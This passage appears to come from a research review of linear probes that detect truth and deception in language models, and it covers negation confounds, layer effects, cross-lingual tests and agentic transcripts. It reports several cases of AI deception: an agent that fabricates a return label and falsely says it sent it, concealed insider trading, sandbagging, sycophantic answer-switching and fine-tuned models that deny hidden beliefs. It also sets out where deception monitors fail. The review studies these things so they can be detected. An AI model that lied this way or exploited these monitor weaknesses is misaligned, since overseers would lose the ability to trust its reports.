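Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity (affirmative or negated). The number τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, does so only when the statements are affirmative, and with negated statements it points the opposite way.

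If half the statements of each kind are true, subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones gives the direction a difference-of-means probe would learn from each kind of training data.

| Training data | Difference of means |
|---|---|
| Affirmative statements only | 2(t_G + t_P) |
| Negated statements only | 2(t_G − t_P) |
| Equal numbers of both | 2t_G |

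A probe trained on affirmative statements therefore mixes the two directions. On negated statements, its average score for true statements exceeds its average for false ones by 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²). If the two vectors are equally long, the difference is zero and the probe performs at chance. If t_P is longer, the probe scores false negated statements higher on average than true ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves the general direction, t_G.

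The confound in the affirmative data is the product τp, which predicts the label and behaves like the close association between "Paris" and "France". Polarity alone can't predict the label, because it is the same for every affirmative statement. Balancing polarity breaks the link between τp and truth. Negation is also an unusually clean case, because "Paris is not in France" is false on any account of truth, and nobody disputes the labels of the new examples as they might with obedient lies. Researchers can therefore build the reversed target without first deciding the question they want to test.

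Bürger and colleagues tested the formula mainly on the chat version of LLaMA3-8B, at layer 12. They collected six sets of statements, on cities, translations, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors and general science, and negated every statement. They fitted t_G and t_P by least squares on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The general direction, t_G, had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, as the formula implies.

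They also trained a single direction on progressively more kinds of statement. A direction fitted on affirmative statements about cities transferred to affirmative scientific facts but not to negated ones. Once the training data included negations, the direction worked on negated statements and also worked better on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data. Adding those joined statements to the training data then helped only marginally.

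When Bürger and colleagues removed both truth directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction it found was useless on other topics. Each topic evidently has features that correlate with truth only within that topic, so the researchers also balanced topics by training on equal numbers of statements from each.

To measure how much truth-related structure two directions capture, Bürger and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average activation and averaged over statements with the same label. The two largest principal components then explained more than 60 percent of the remaining variance and nearly coincided with t_G and t_P (cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97). These components explain only about 10 percent of the variance in the raw activations, so most of what the model represents about a sentence lies outside them.

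Even with balanced data, the results depended a lot on the fitting method. Bürger and colleagues compared four methods, all trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. Their own method scores each activation along t_G and along a separate direction for polarity, then fits a logistic regression to those two scores. Another of the four, contrast-consistent search, uses no truth labels and looks for a direction that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely. They tested the methods on new topics and on 104 replies in which the model had clearly lied or clearly told the truth while playing roles such as an estate agent with a reason to hide a termite problem.

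| Method | Accuracy on new topics | Accuracy on role-played replies |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and polarity directions | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

Logistic regression was slightly ahead on new topics but far behind on role-played lies. The threshold explains only part of its drop on the lies, because its AUROC there was also lower, at about 0.86 compared with about 1.00 for the general direction.

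The role-play result has its own confound. The model mostly lied when the scenario gave it an incentive and told the truth when it didn't, so a direction for "incentive to lie" would have scored well too. Bürger and colleagues' method correctly classified 82 percent of the honest replies given despite an incentive, but there were only six such replies, so the check is weak.

### Layer and model size

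Under the formula, transfer to negations depends on the relative length of t_G and t_P, and those lengths change from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three other models. A probe trained only on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on held-out affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. Its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but it transferred well to them in the middle layers.

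The variance shares are consistent with the calculation. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1, so a probe that mixes them should rank negations backwards. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33. In later layers, the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture holds at one stage of the model's processing rather than universally. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in Llama-2-13B, where the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposed in early layers, then became perpendicular, and finally aligned.

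How much balancing the training data appears to help therefore depends on the layer. At layer 7, the unbalanced probe is reliably wrong about negations, so balancing can help a lot, while in the middle layers there is little left to fix. Researchers can't detect this difference from in-domain accuracy, which is nearly perfect in both places. The common rule of picking the layer where true and false activations are furthest apart, relative to their spread, doesn't solve the problem either, because Bürger and colleagues used it and chose a layer where the polarity-sensitive feature was still strong.

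The best layer also varies with the task. Truth directions for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" appeared in much later layers than those for cities. So did directions for statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. With only two cities, the direction appeared early, and Poulis and colleagues suspect that the model compares two facts instead of counting. They also found that instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the direction and can improve its transfer between factual tasks.

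Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue instead that the failures under negation occurred because the models were too weak. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negations, across six topics and eight models.

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
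| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 |

Bao and colleagues found that the type of probe hardly mattered from Llama-2-13B-Chat upward. They therefore dispute the conclusion that probing methods caused the inconsistency and attribute it to the models instead. To check whether probes would find a truth direction even where none existed, they also randomised the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and trained probes on animal classes. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

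The trend with model size is plausible, and Marks and Tegmark found a similar one. True and false "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate along opposite directions in Llama-2-13B, but along the same direction in Llama-2-70B. However, Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, so some of their successes may be barely better than chance. They also tested each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two truth directions evenly matched and where transfer should be uncertain. A model that fails at that layer may succeed a few layers later. To separate the effects of model size and layer depth, someone would have to repeat the comparison at every layer of each model.

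### From statements to questions

Researchers supplied the statements discussed so far, and the model only read them. Azizian and colleagues tested whether a direction can separate a model's own correct answers from its incorrect ones. They used three models and seven question-answering datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Another language model judged each answer against the reference answer, and they trained a probe to predict that judgment from the activation at the end of the answer.

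Probes trained on one general-knowledge dataset worked on the others. For most other pairs of datasets, the transferred probe did much worse than one trained on the target dataset, and transfer was especially poor for biology and mathematics. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). When Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use few dimensions, most pairs shared less than 15 percent of those dimensions.

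Azizian and colleagues also tried to improve transfer with more varied training. Probes trained on six datasets still performed considerably worse on the seventh. So did the best weighted combination of six separate probes, even when the weights were chosen using the seventh dataset's labels, which suggests that its truth direction lies outside the span of the other six. A more complex probe with 16 small networks did no better. The researchers conclude that language models have several irreconcilable geometries of truth.

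"Orthogonal" overstates how different these directions are. Two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 is far above chance. The label also differs from the one in the statement datasets. A model that gives a wrong answer often hasn't learned the right one, so these probes may depend on signs of confidence, which could well differ between arithmetic and biology. Their failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence against a general direction for statements whose truth the model has learned.

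Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on simple affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on answers to multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA. On MMLU, these probes had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. A probe trained on the target dataset therefore doesn't always give an upper bound on transfer performance, at least when that dataset has few or noisy examples.

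In a practical trial, a probe discarded trivia answers that it scored as probably false. Before this filtering, 55.3 percent of the answers were correct. The probe kept 80.3 percent of all answers, and 64.1 percent of those were correct. So the direction transfers, but a user who relied on the probe would still get a wrong answer more than a third of the time.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

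Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, try to reconcile the two camps. They propose that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, and how well it transfers depends on which ones it picked up.

To test this, they built datasets for five types of truth:

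- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as facts about boiling points
- logical, such as an inference from two premises
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, in which the model judges whether a described action is wrong

The four types other than ethical have about 1,200 statements each. A language model wrote the statements and their false counterparts, and was instructed to vary how it made them false. Some false versions insert "not", while others change a number or swap a name, so the word "not" alone doesn't show whether a statement is true. The ethical set has 4,000 examples from an existing benchmark.

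Ying and colleagues added two kinds of lie, one of which is sycophancy, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. They recorded Llama-3.3-70B's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who states an answer. If the user favours D and the model switches from A to D, the example counts as a lie. The matching honest example has the same biography and question, but the user favours A and the model keeps A. The model ends up agreeing with the user in both, so agreement alone can't distinguish the lie from the honest answer. The model switched to the user's answer on only 8.5 percent of questions.

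In the other, expectation-inverted set, a true or false statement follows the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies because the user expects false ones.

Within each domain, probes had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked on the other four. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, these probes scored about 0.55, barely above chance. Previously published probes also failed on these lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five truth types.

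This probe would score 0.72 if reversed, so it contained a fair amount of information about factual truth. It came out reversed because of how the answers were labelled. Von Klinski and colleagues labelled answers to similar forced-opposite questions by factual correctness. Under their convention, the expectation-inverted labels would flip, and the same probe would look like a mediocre truth direction instead of a reversed one. Whether transfer failed here therefore depends on whether honesty means stating facts or meeting the listener's expectations.

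### What joint training recovers

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it did well on each, roughly matching the best probe for that domain. They infer that a general direction exists but that training on one domain fails to find it. On this reading, poor transfer between two domains doesn't show that the model lacks a shared representation.

The joint probe recovers a feature that depends on the prompt as well as on factual truth. The honest statement is the true one under ordinary prompts and the false one under the "dishonest person" prompt, so a single direction can classify both correctly only if the activations contain a feature that points toward truth under the first and toward falsehood under the second. This feature has the same form as t_P, with the prompt in place of polarity. Bürger and colleagues added negations so that a feature of this form would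 cancel out, but the joint probe is trained on labels that favor using one.

The joint probe might also combine several separate directions instead of capturing one shared feature. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than each probe on its own task. They took this as a sign that the seven directions hardly overlap, since overlapping probes should interfere when added. Ying and colleagues got a similar result but took it as evidence of a general direction.

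A small calculation shows how both readings can fit. Suppose seven tasks each have their own direction, all seven directions are perpendicular, and the classes in each task differ by 4 along that task's direction and not at all along the others. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, each probe has an AUROC of Φ(4/√2), or 0.998, on its own task. The sum of all seven directions has the same gap between classes but includes the noise from every direction, so its AUROC is Φ(4/√14), or 0.857. If the noise along the other six directions has a variance of only 0.1, the sum's AUROC is 0.987. A sum of unrelated directions can therefore perform almost as well as a single shared direction.

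A better test would use a domain left out of the training data, where a shared feature, unlike a bundle, should still work. The seven-dataset experiment included this test, and the probes performed much worse. Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transfer robustly to new tasks, so the number and variety of datasets may matter. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss a new type of deception.

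### Why cosine similarity misleads

Part of the dispute comes from how researchers compare directions. Ordinary cosine similarity weights every dimension equally. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lies in fewer than 100 or 200 of them. Two probes can differ greatly in dimensions where the activations barely vary, and this doesn't affect their scores.

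Ying and colleagues therefore use a Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations. For example, the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they look nearly opposite. But if the data have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.995, and the two directions would rank almost every example alike.

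Across all pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes predicted the AUROC of transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, and didn't distinguish strong transfer, such as the definitional probe on empirical statements (AUROC 0.99), from weak transfer, such as the sycophancy probe on definitional statements (0.60). In simulations with five data distributions, the Mahalanobis cosine had an R² of at least 0.957, and the ordinary cosine at most 0.553. This weakens the argument from near-orthogonal directions, because probes with an ordinary cosine near zero can still transfer almost perfectly.

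The R² of 0.98 is less surprising than it seems, though, because the formula is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. One of the probes comes from the test domain and ranks its examples nearly perfectly, so a probe with correlated scores will rank them well too. Training the test-domain probe also requires labelled data from that domain, so the measure can't predict transfer to a setting without labels. It can show that two directions agree on a given set of texts, but not why they agree.

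### Erasure and steering

A joint probe that performs well shows that some direction works in every domain. To show that narrower directions exist alongside it, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The accuracy of the first of these general directions ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which a model conceals insider trading.

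After deleting the general directions and others shared by several domains, they trained new probes on one domain at a time. Most of these probes were still accurate in their own domain but near chance elsewhere. In another experiment, they erased the linear information about one truth type and retrained probes on the rest. The retrained probes stayed perfect in their own domains and failed completely on the erased type. Those probes transferred well to some other domains and not at all to others. In a mathematical model of these patterns, directions shared by three to six domains had the most weight.

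A direction that predicts the label in only one dataset could capture a narrow kind of truth or a confound in that dataset. Accuracy can't distinguish the two, since both would remain after erasing everything the domains share. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their model-written statements may contain spurious features.

Steering experiments give some independent evidence. Directions were added to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. The outcome measured was the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The directions for single domains increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5 percent. The general direction reduced it by 0.07. For questions where the model was already most confident, the changes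 were about +0.10 and −0.11, respectively.

So most of the narrow directions affect the model in a way that a quirk of the dataset probably wouldn't. But the effects are small, and the test uses factual questions, which favours directions learned from factual statements. The general direction also includes whatever separates sycophantic answers from honest ones, and the direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be good for monitoring but poor for steering, possibly because they are combinations that a probe can read but the model doesn't use.

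They also compared base models with the chat models trained from them. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B. In the chat versions this fell to 0.62 and 0.59. The Qwen models showed the same drop only when the researchers regularised the probes more strongly. The source statements were the same for each pair of models, so a direction may stop transferring after further training even when the data are balanced in the same way.

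### Other languages

Bürger and colleagues also tested whether a direction learned in English works in German. They machine-translated the first 50 statements of each of their six topics and the negated versions, 600 statements in all, and Bürger, a native speaker, checked every translation. Probes trained only on English affirmative and negated statements classified sentences such as "Die Stadt Ajmer liegt in Russland" (the city of Ajmer is in Russia). The method based on truth and polarity directions was only a few percentage points less accurate in German than in English. Adding German statements to the principal component analysis produced no significant third component, so there didn't seem to be a separate truth direction for German.

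Because half the German statements are negated, neither close association nor likelihood can explain the result. A direction that responded to the English word "not" would also do poorly, since German negates with "nicht" or "kein". But the German sentences restate facts from the English datasets used for training, often with the same names, so the test changes little besides the language. German is also closely related to English, so the direction might not work in a language with another script, or one the model has seen much less of.

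Whether a truth direction transfers across languages is separate from how truthfully the model answers in each language. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly in English and 60 percent in Swahili. A truth direction fitted on English might still rank true Swahili statements above false ones for facts the model has learned. The direction could also fail in a language in which the model answers well, if the model represents truth differently there.

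Accuracy may be low in a new language because the model doesn't know the facts in that language or because the English direction doesn't fit. Training a probe on statements in the new language helps to distinguish these explanations. If this probe does well where the English direction does badly, the activations distinguish true statements from false ones, and the problem is the direction.

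## Do deception directions carry over from scripted lies to agentic transcripts?

An agentic transcript is the record of a model working over many steps with tools. Moving to one from a scripted lie changes nearly everything about the text at once, whereas translating a statement into German changes little besides the words. Deception directions fitted on scripted lies have reached AUROCs above 0.95 in some realistic settings, but directions built the same way have performed at or below chance on other kinds of lie.

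*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wanted to return a cabinet and forward the return-label email to a friend. The attachment was unreadable, so the agent wrote its own "return label" file under the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. Nobody told it to lie, and a reader can recognise the lie only by comparing the report with earlier tool output.

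A scripted lie is much simpler than an agentic transcript. The system prompt contains an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, and the reply is a single factual statement that a researcher supplied.

| | Scripted lie | Agentic transcript | Covariate the change could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One sentence | Many turns, 16 on average in AgentDecept | Length, or position in the text |
| Format | One question or instruction, one reply | Plans, reports and corrections | The wording of a question and answer |
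| Tool calls | None | Code, files and error messages | Anything specific to ordinary prose |
| Author | A researcher or another model | The model itself | How surprising the model finds the text |
| Instruction | An order to deceive | Often only an incentive | The order itself |

All five can change together, so a lower AUROC doesn't identify the covariate responsible.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording. They trained these probes on agentic transcripts and synthetic dialogues, so the probes don't test transfer from scripted lies. They replayed every transcript through a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so the activations come from a model reading the lie, not from the agent that told it.

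### From instructed dishonesty to insider trading

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trains linear probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on two datasets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contains responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The paper then tests the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately does badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The probes' AUROCs range from 0.96 to 0.999.

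The contrasting instructions are an unusually strict form of balancing. As Natarajan and colleagues describe the method, each factual statement appears once after an honest system prompt and once after a deceptive one. Their own version also drops the last five tokens of the statement, so the probe is applied to "The blue whale is the" but not to the "largest" or "smallest" that follows. Neither wording nor falsity can predict the label, because both halves of a pair contain the same text.

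Only the system prompt is left to predict the label. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes detect an intent to deceive, but a direction for "the prompt contains an order to deceive" would fit the training data equally well. The insider-trading test partly separates these two readings because the model deceives there without an order. A direction that tracked only the order should score about 0.5.

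A practical detector also needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs so that the probe flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, and reported that it then caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2 percent.

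The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, but it shows that a detection rate can leave out a lot about a probe's performance. We also can't use a false-positive rate measured on unrelated chat to estimate how often the probe flags honest replies in settings closer to the one being tested, and these probes have raised false alarms on fiction and role-play. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the performance insufficient as a robust defence.

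### The same method on other kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets of replies that a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, generated itself. Several of the datasets come from MASK, a benchmark that uses pressure to get a model to contradict what it believes. The default probe uses the generic instruction to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. They also wrote 23 pairs of prompts based on a taxonomy of deception. Sixteen pairs cover types such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and the other seven are controls.

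| Test data | AUROC, default prompt pair | AUROC, best pair from the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game, with an explicit prompt to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The default probe did best where the prompt still tells the model to lie. It was near chance on sandbagging and ranked the replies backwards on known facts. The direction seems to rely partly on the instruction to deceive. The sandbagging result isn't directly comparable with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' results, though, because their model was almost eight times as large.

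Probes trained on the test datasets had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so poor linear separability can't explain the failures there. With 0.5 as the floor and 0.993 as the ceiling, the default probe covers a little under 40 percent of the range on average, and the best pair for each dataset covers about 60 percent. That ceiling may be too high, as with any probe trained on the target data.

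The best-pair column is also optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues ran all 23 probes on each dataset and reported the highest score, which is partly luck. If all the probes were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score would beat the average by nearly 0.06. The gain is probably not all luck, though, because in experiments on synthetic data, where the researchers knew the type of deception in advance, the probes matched to that type often still beat the default one.

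The estimate that the prompt pair explains a large share of the variation in AUROC comes from 2,000 probes with different prompts, factual statements, layers and token positions. Repeating the analysis on a larger model gave nearly the same breakdown of the variation.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
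| Token positions | 0.6% | 0.3% |

This weakens the case that matched pairs remove confounds. These probes all had the same replies in both classes, but that balanced the part of the data that mattered least. Two system prompts always differ in more than honesty, for example in the role they assign or the motive they suggest, and the pairing keeps those differences.

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a larger collection of lies and honest replies from several open models. Cooney and colleagues report that probes of this kind scored near chance in many of its settings, as did a detector based on the probabilities of a model's answers to follow-up questions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) add in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that existing detectors fail especially when the transcript alone isn't enough to identify the lie.

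Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to detect lies in the Liars' Bench data for four language models, varying how many layers of activations each network could use. On the kinds of lie in the training data, most of the benefit came from access to the layer nearest the output. On unseen kinds, adding layers didn't always help, although making the networks larger still did. One explanation is that extra layers give the networks more features that predict lying only in the training data.

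### Lies with and without an order

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tests transfer both ways between instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt contains a scenario and a true fact, and the user asks about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also orders the model to be honest, to fabricate something or to leave something out. In the spontaneous set, the prompt contains an incentive to deceive but no such order, and another language model labels the replies honest or deceptive.

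| Training data | Test data | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 | 0.893 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on deceptive replies and the accuracy on honest ones. The spontaneous data are harder to classify even for a probe trained on them, which accounts for some of the asymmetry. But the instructed probe's AUROC is also 0.063 below what is achievable on its target, compared with 0.001 for the spontaneous probe.

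We would expect this asymmetry if the order to deceive were a confound. The order predicts the label perfectly in the instructed set, but no reply in the spontaneous set follows such an order, so it can't contribute to the direction learned there. The spontaneous data are therefore balanced on this covariate, although Luikham didn't set out to balance it.

Other explanations fit too. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them will easily detect the obvious ones. The judge's noisier labels may also have made the probe less reliant on quirks of the setting. Isolating the effect of the order would require adding it to the spontaneous data and changing nothing else.

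The score of 0.918 also depends on the choice of tokens. The probe was trained on the last token of the prompt and applied to the tokens of the reply, the best combination Luikham found for this transfer. In the spontaneous data, a probe that used only the last prompt token had an AUROC of 0.604, so the model's activations gave little sign of deception before the reply began.

Transfer was much worse when the probe also had to identify the kind of deception in a reply. A probe trained on spontaneous data correctly labelled 92.5 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 77.1 percent of omissions. A probe trained on instructed data correctly labelled only 16.4 and 39.3 percent, though it correctly labelled 99.5 percent of honest replies. The signal shared by the two settings seems to separate deceptive replies from honest ones but not to identify the kind of deception.

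At layer 35, the spontaneous and instructed directions had cosine similarities of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 by chance. Each direction also worked for steering in the other's setting. When Luikham steered the model away from deception, 96.6 percent of fabricated replies became honest with the instructed direction and 86.2 percent with the spontaneous one. Random directions made 35 percent honest. The model rarely fabricated without being told to, so these percentages rest on few scenarios. Still, the instructed direction was better at steering despite being worse at detection, so ranking the two by steering would reverse their order for detection.

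### Training on half the lie types

A common explanation for failed transfer is that researchers train detectors on lies the tested model never told. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to avoid this problem by collecting about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, mostly lies the models had produced themselves. To establish that a false reply was a lie, they first asked the model the question neutrally, then checked whether it contradicted that answer under pressure.

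Their detectors are Gemma 3 models fine-tuned to read a transcript and answer whether they had lied, not concept directions. Fine-tuning changes how the model processes the text, which a probe doesn't do. If the limits of a linear probe were the main obstacle, these detectors should have done better.

The researchers trained on half the lie types, with equal numbers of lies and truths, and tested on the rest. On the types in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely above what the same models achieved when asked directly. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

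Detectors transferred mainly between similar settings. A detector trained on a model's denials that it could do ASCII tasks worked on a model that underplayed its chess ability, since both involve a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play, and detectors trained on other types of deception almost never caught sandbagging. Even when the training data has equal numbers of lies and truths, a detector can still learn that agreeing with the user, or claiming to be incapable, goes with lying in one setting.

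But some of the labels may be wrong. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. Among cases where a model judged its own earlier statements too favourably, 46 percent were unstable. Hopkins and colleagues also point out that a model playing a company spokesman may not hold the belief it stated under neutral questioning. In that case the spokesman's statements wouldn't be lies, and a detector trained on them would learn to spot a change of context and fail on lies elsewhere.

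### Models with hidden beliefs

Cooney and colleagues addressed the labelling problem by building models whose beliefs they could check. A model fine-tuned to say the sky is green isn't lying if it has come to believe the sentence or has only learned to say it by reflex. The researchers surveyed seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

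They therefore trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, that reason openly about a hidden belief and deny it in their replies. One model believes its user is a woman. When the user asks for a French translation, the model notes this belief in its reasoning and chooses feminine word forms. When the user asks directly whether the model thinks the user is male or female, it reasons that it should deny knowing and replies that it has no information.

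For comparison, Cooney and colleagues built about 5,000 ordinary prompted examples from trivia questions that the tested model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, using 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They tested four detectors: a probe of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, a new probe trained on follow-up questions about whether the model had lied, a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers, and a language model that reads the reasoning.

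All four methods did better on the prompted lies when the models were more capable, across 31 models ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The two probes and the probability classifier had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on the corresponding base models. On the models with hidden beliefs, the two existing methods fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and the new follow-up probe fell to 0.65. The language model that reads the reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had given it an advantage by selecting models that state their beliefs in their reasoning.

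These models lie without being told to at test time, their false statements are about themselves, and fine-tuning has changed their activations. Any of these differences could explain the drop. Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. If fine-tuning raised the scores of lies and honest answers equally, a detector could rank them as well as before, yet its balanced accuracy could fall to 0.5 because every answer would score above the threshold. A balanced accuracy near chance is therefore weaker evidence against a direction than an AUROC near chance.

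### A large balanced dataset

The dataset behind *Telling FIBS* is the largest attempt so far to remove such shortcuts from deception training data. It contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format. The labels record whether the model's last reply contains a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement the model believes to be false. Intent to mislead doesn't affect the label, and true but misleading statements don't count as falsehoods. In most examples, the transcript itself shows that the statement is false, so the same labels work for every model.

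About three-quarters of the transcripts take an existing honest or deceptive exchange and add a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The second reply can be true or false in either case, which gives four groups. The label depends on the second reply, so admitting an earlier lie counts as honest, and denying that an earlier true answer was true counts as a falsehood.

| First exchange | Last reply true | Last reply false |
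|---|---|---|
| Honest | 43,941 | 41,044 |
| Deceptive | 37,567 | 40,464 |

The last reply is false in 48 percent of transcripts that begin honestly and 52 percent of those that begin with deception. A probe that only detected earlier lies would therefore do barely better than chance at identifying a false last reply. Five families contain only two of the four groups, so the balance isn't complete within every family.

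The researchers balanced message count and reply length by discarding examples. Within each family, they grouped the transcripts by number of messages and into ten bands of reply length. They then removed examples of whichever label was too common in a band, until the share of falsehoods there was within 6 percentage points of the share in the whole family or subset. Each label has exactly 81,508 transcripts. In about 39,000 transcripts, the last reply is stock text such as "Yes", which appears under both labels, so a probe has to use the rest of the conversation.

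Authorship was harder to balance. Five of the families contain on-policy replies, which a model wrote in response to the transcript as it stands. The researchers added off-policy replies to these families so that a probe couldn't use the model's own writing as a sign of honesty or deception. But across the whole dataset, models wrote most of the generated replies under an instruction that the researchers later removed, and many of the replies written without one are in the group where both exchanges are honest. Gemma 3 27B and a modified version of it wrote 47 percent of all replies and most of the deceptive ones that followed a hidden instruction. So authorship may still partly predict the label.

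### Long agentic episodes

*Telling FIBS* tests the probes without refitting on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and computing tasks. Only about 5 percent of the probes' training transcripts involve tools. Each of nine models attempted each of 14 tasks 50 times, 25 with only an honest assignment and 25 with a hidden second goal added. The largest Qwen model averaged 31 steps per attempt. The best probes separated steps taken after a model began to pursue the hidden goal from all other steps with an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, a second set of agentic tasks.

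The best probes are not single directions. The researchers compared four designs.

- The linear design fits one direction in each of six layers and averages the resulting probabilities.
- A second design replaces each direction with a small neural network.
- The third pools activations over many tokens and layers, including how they vary together.
- The last is a small transformer that runs on the activations.

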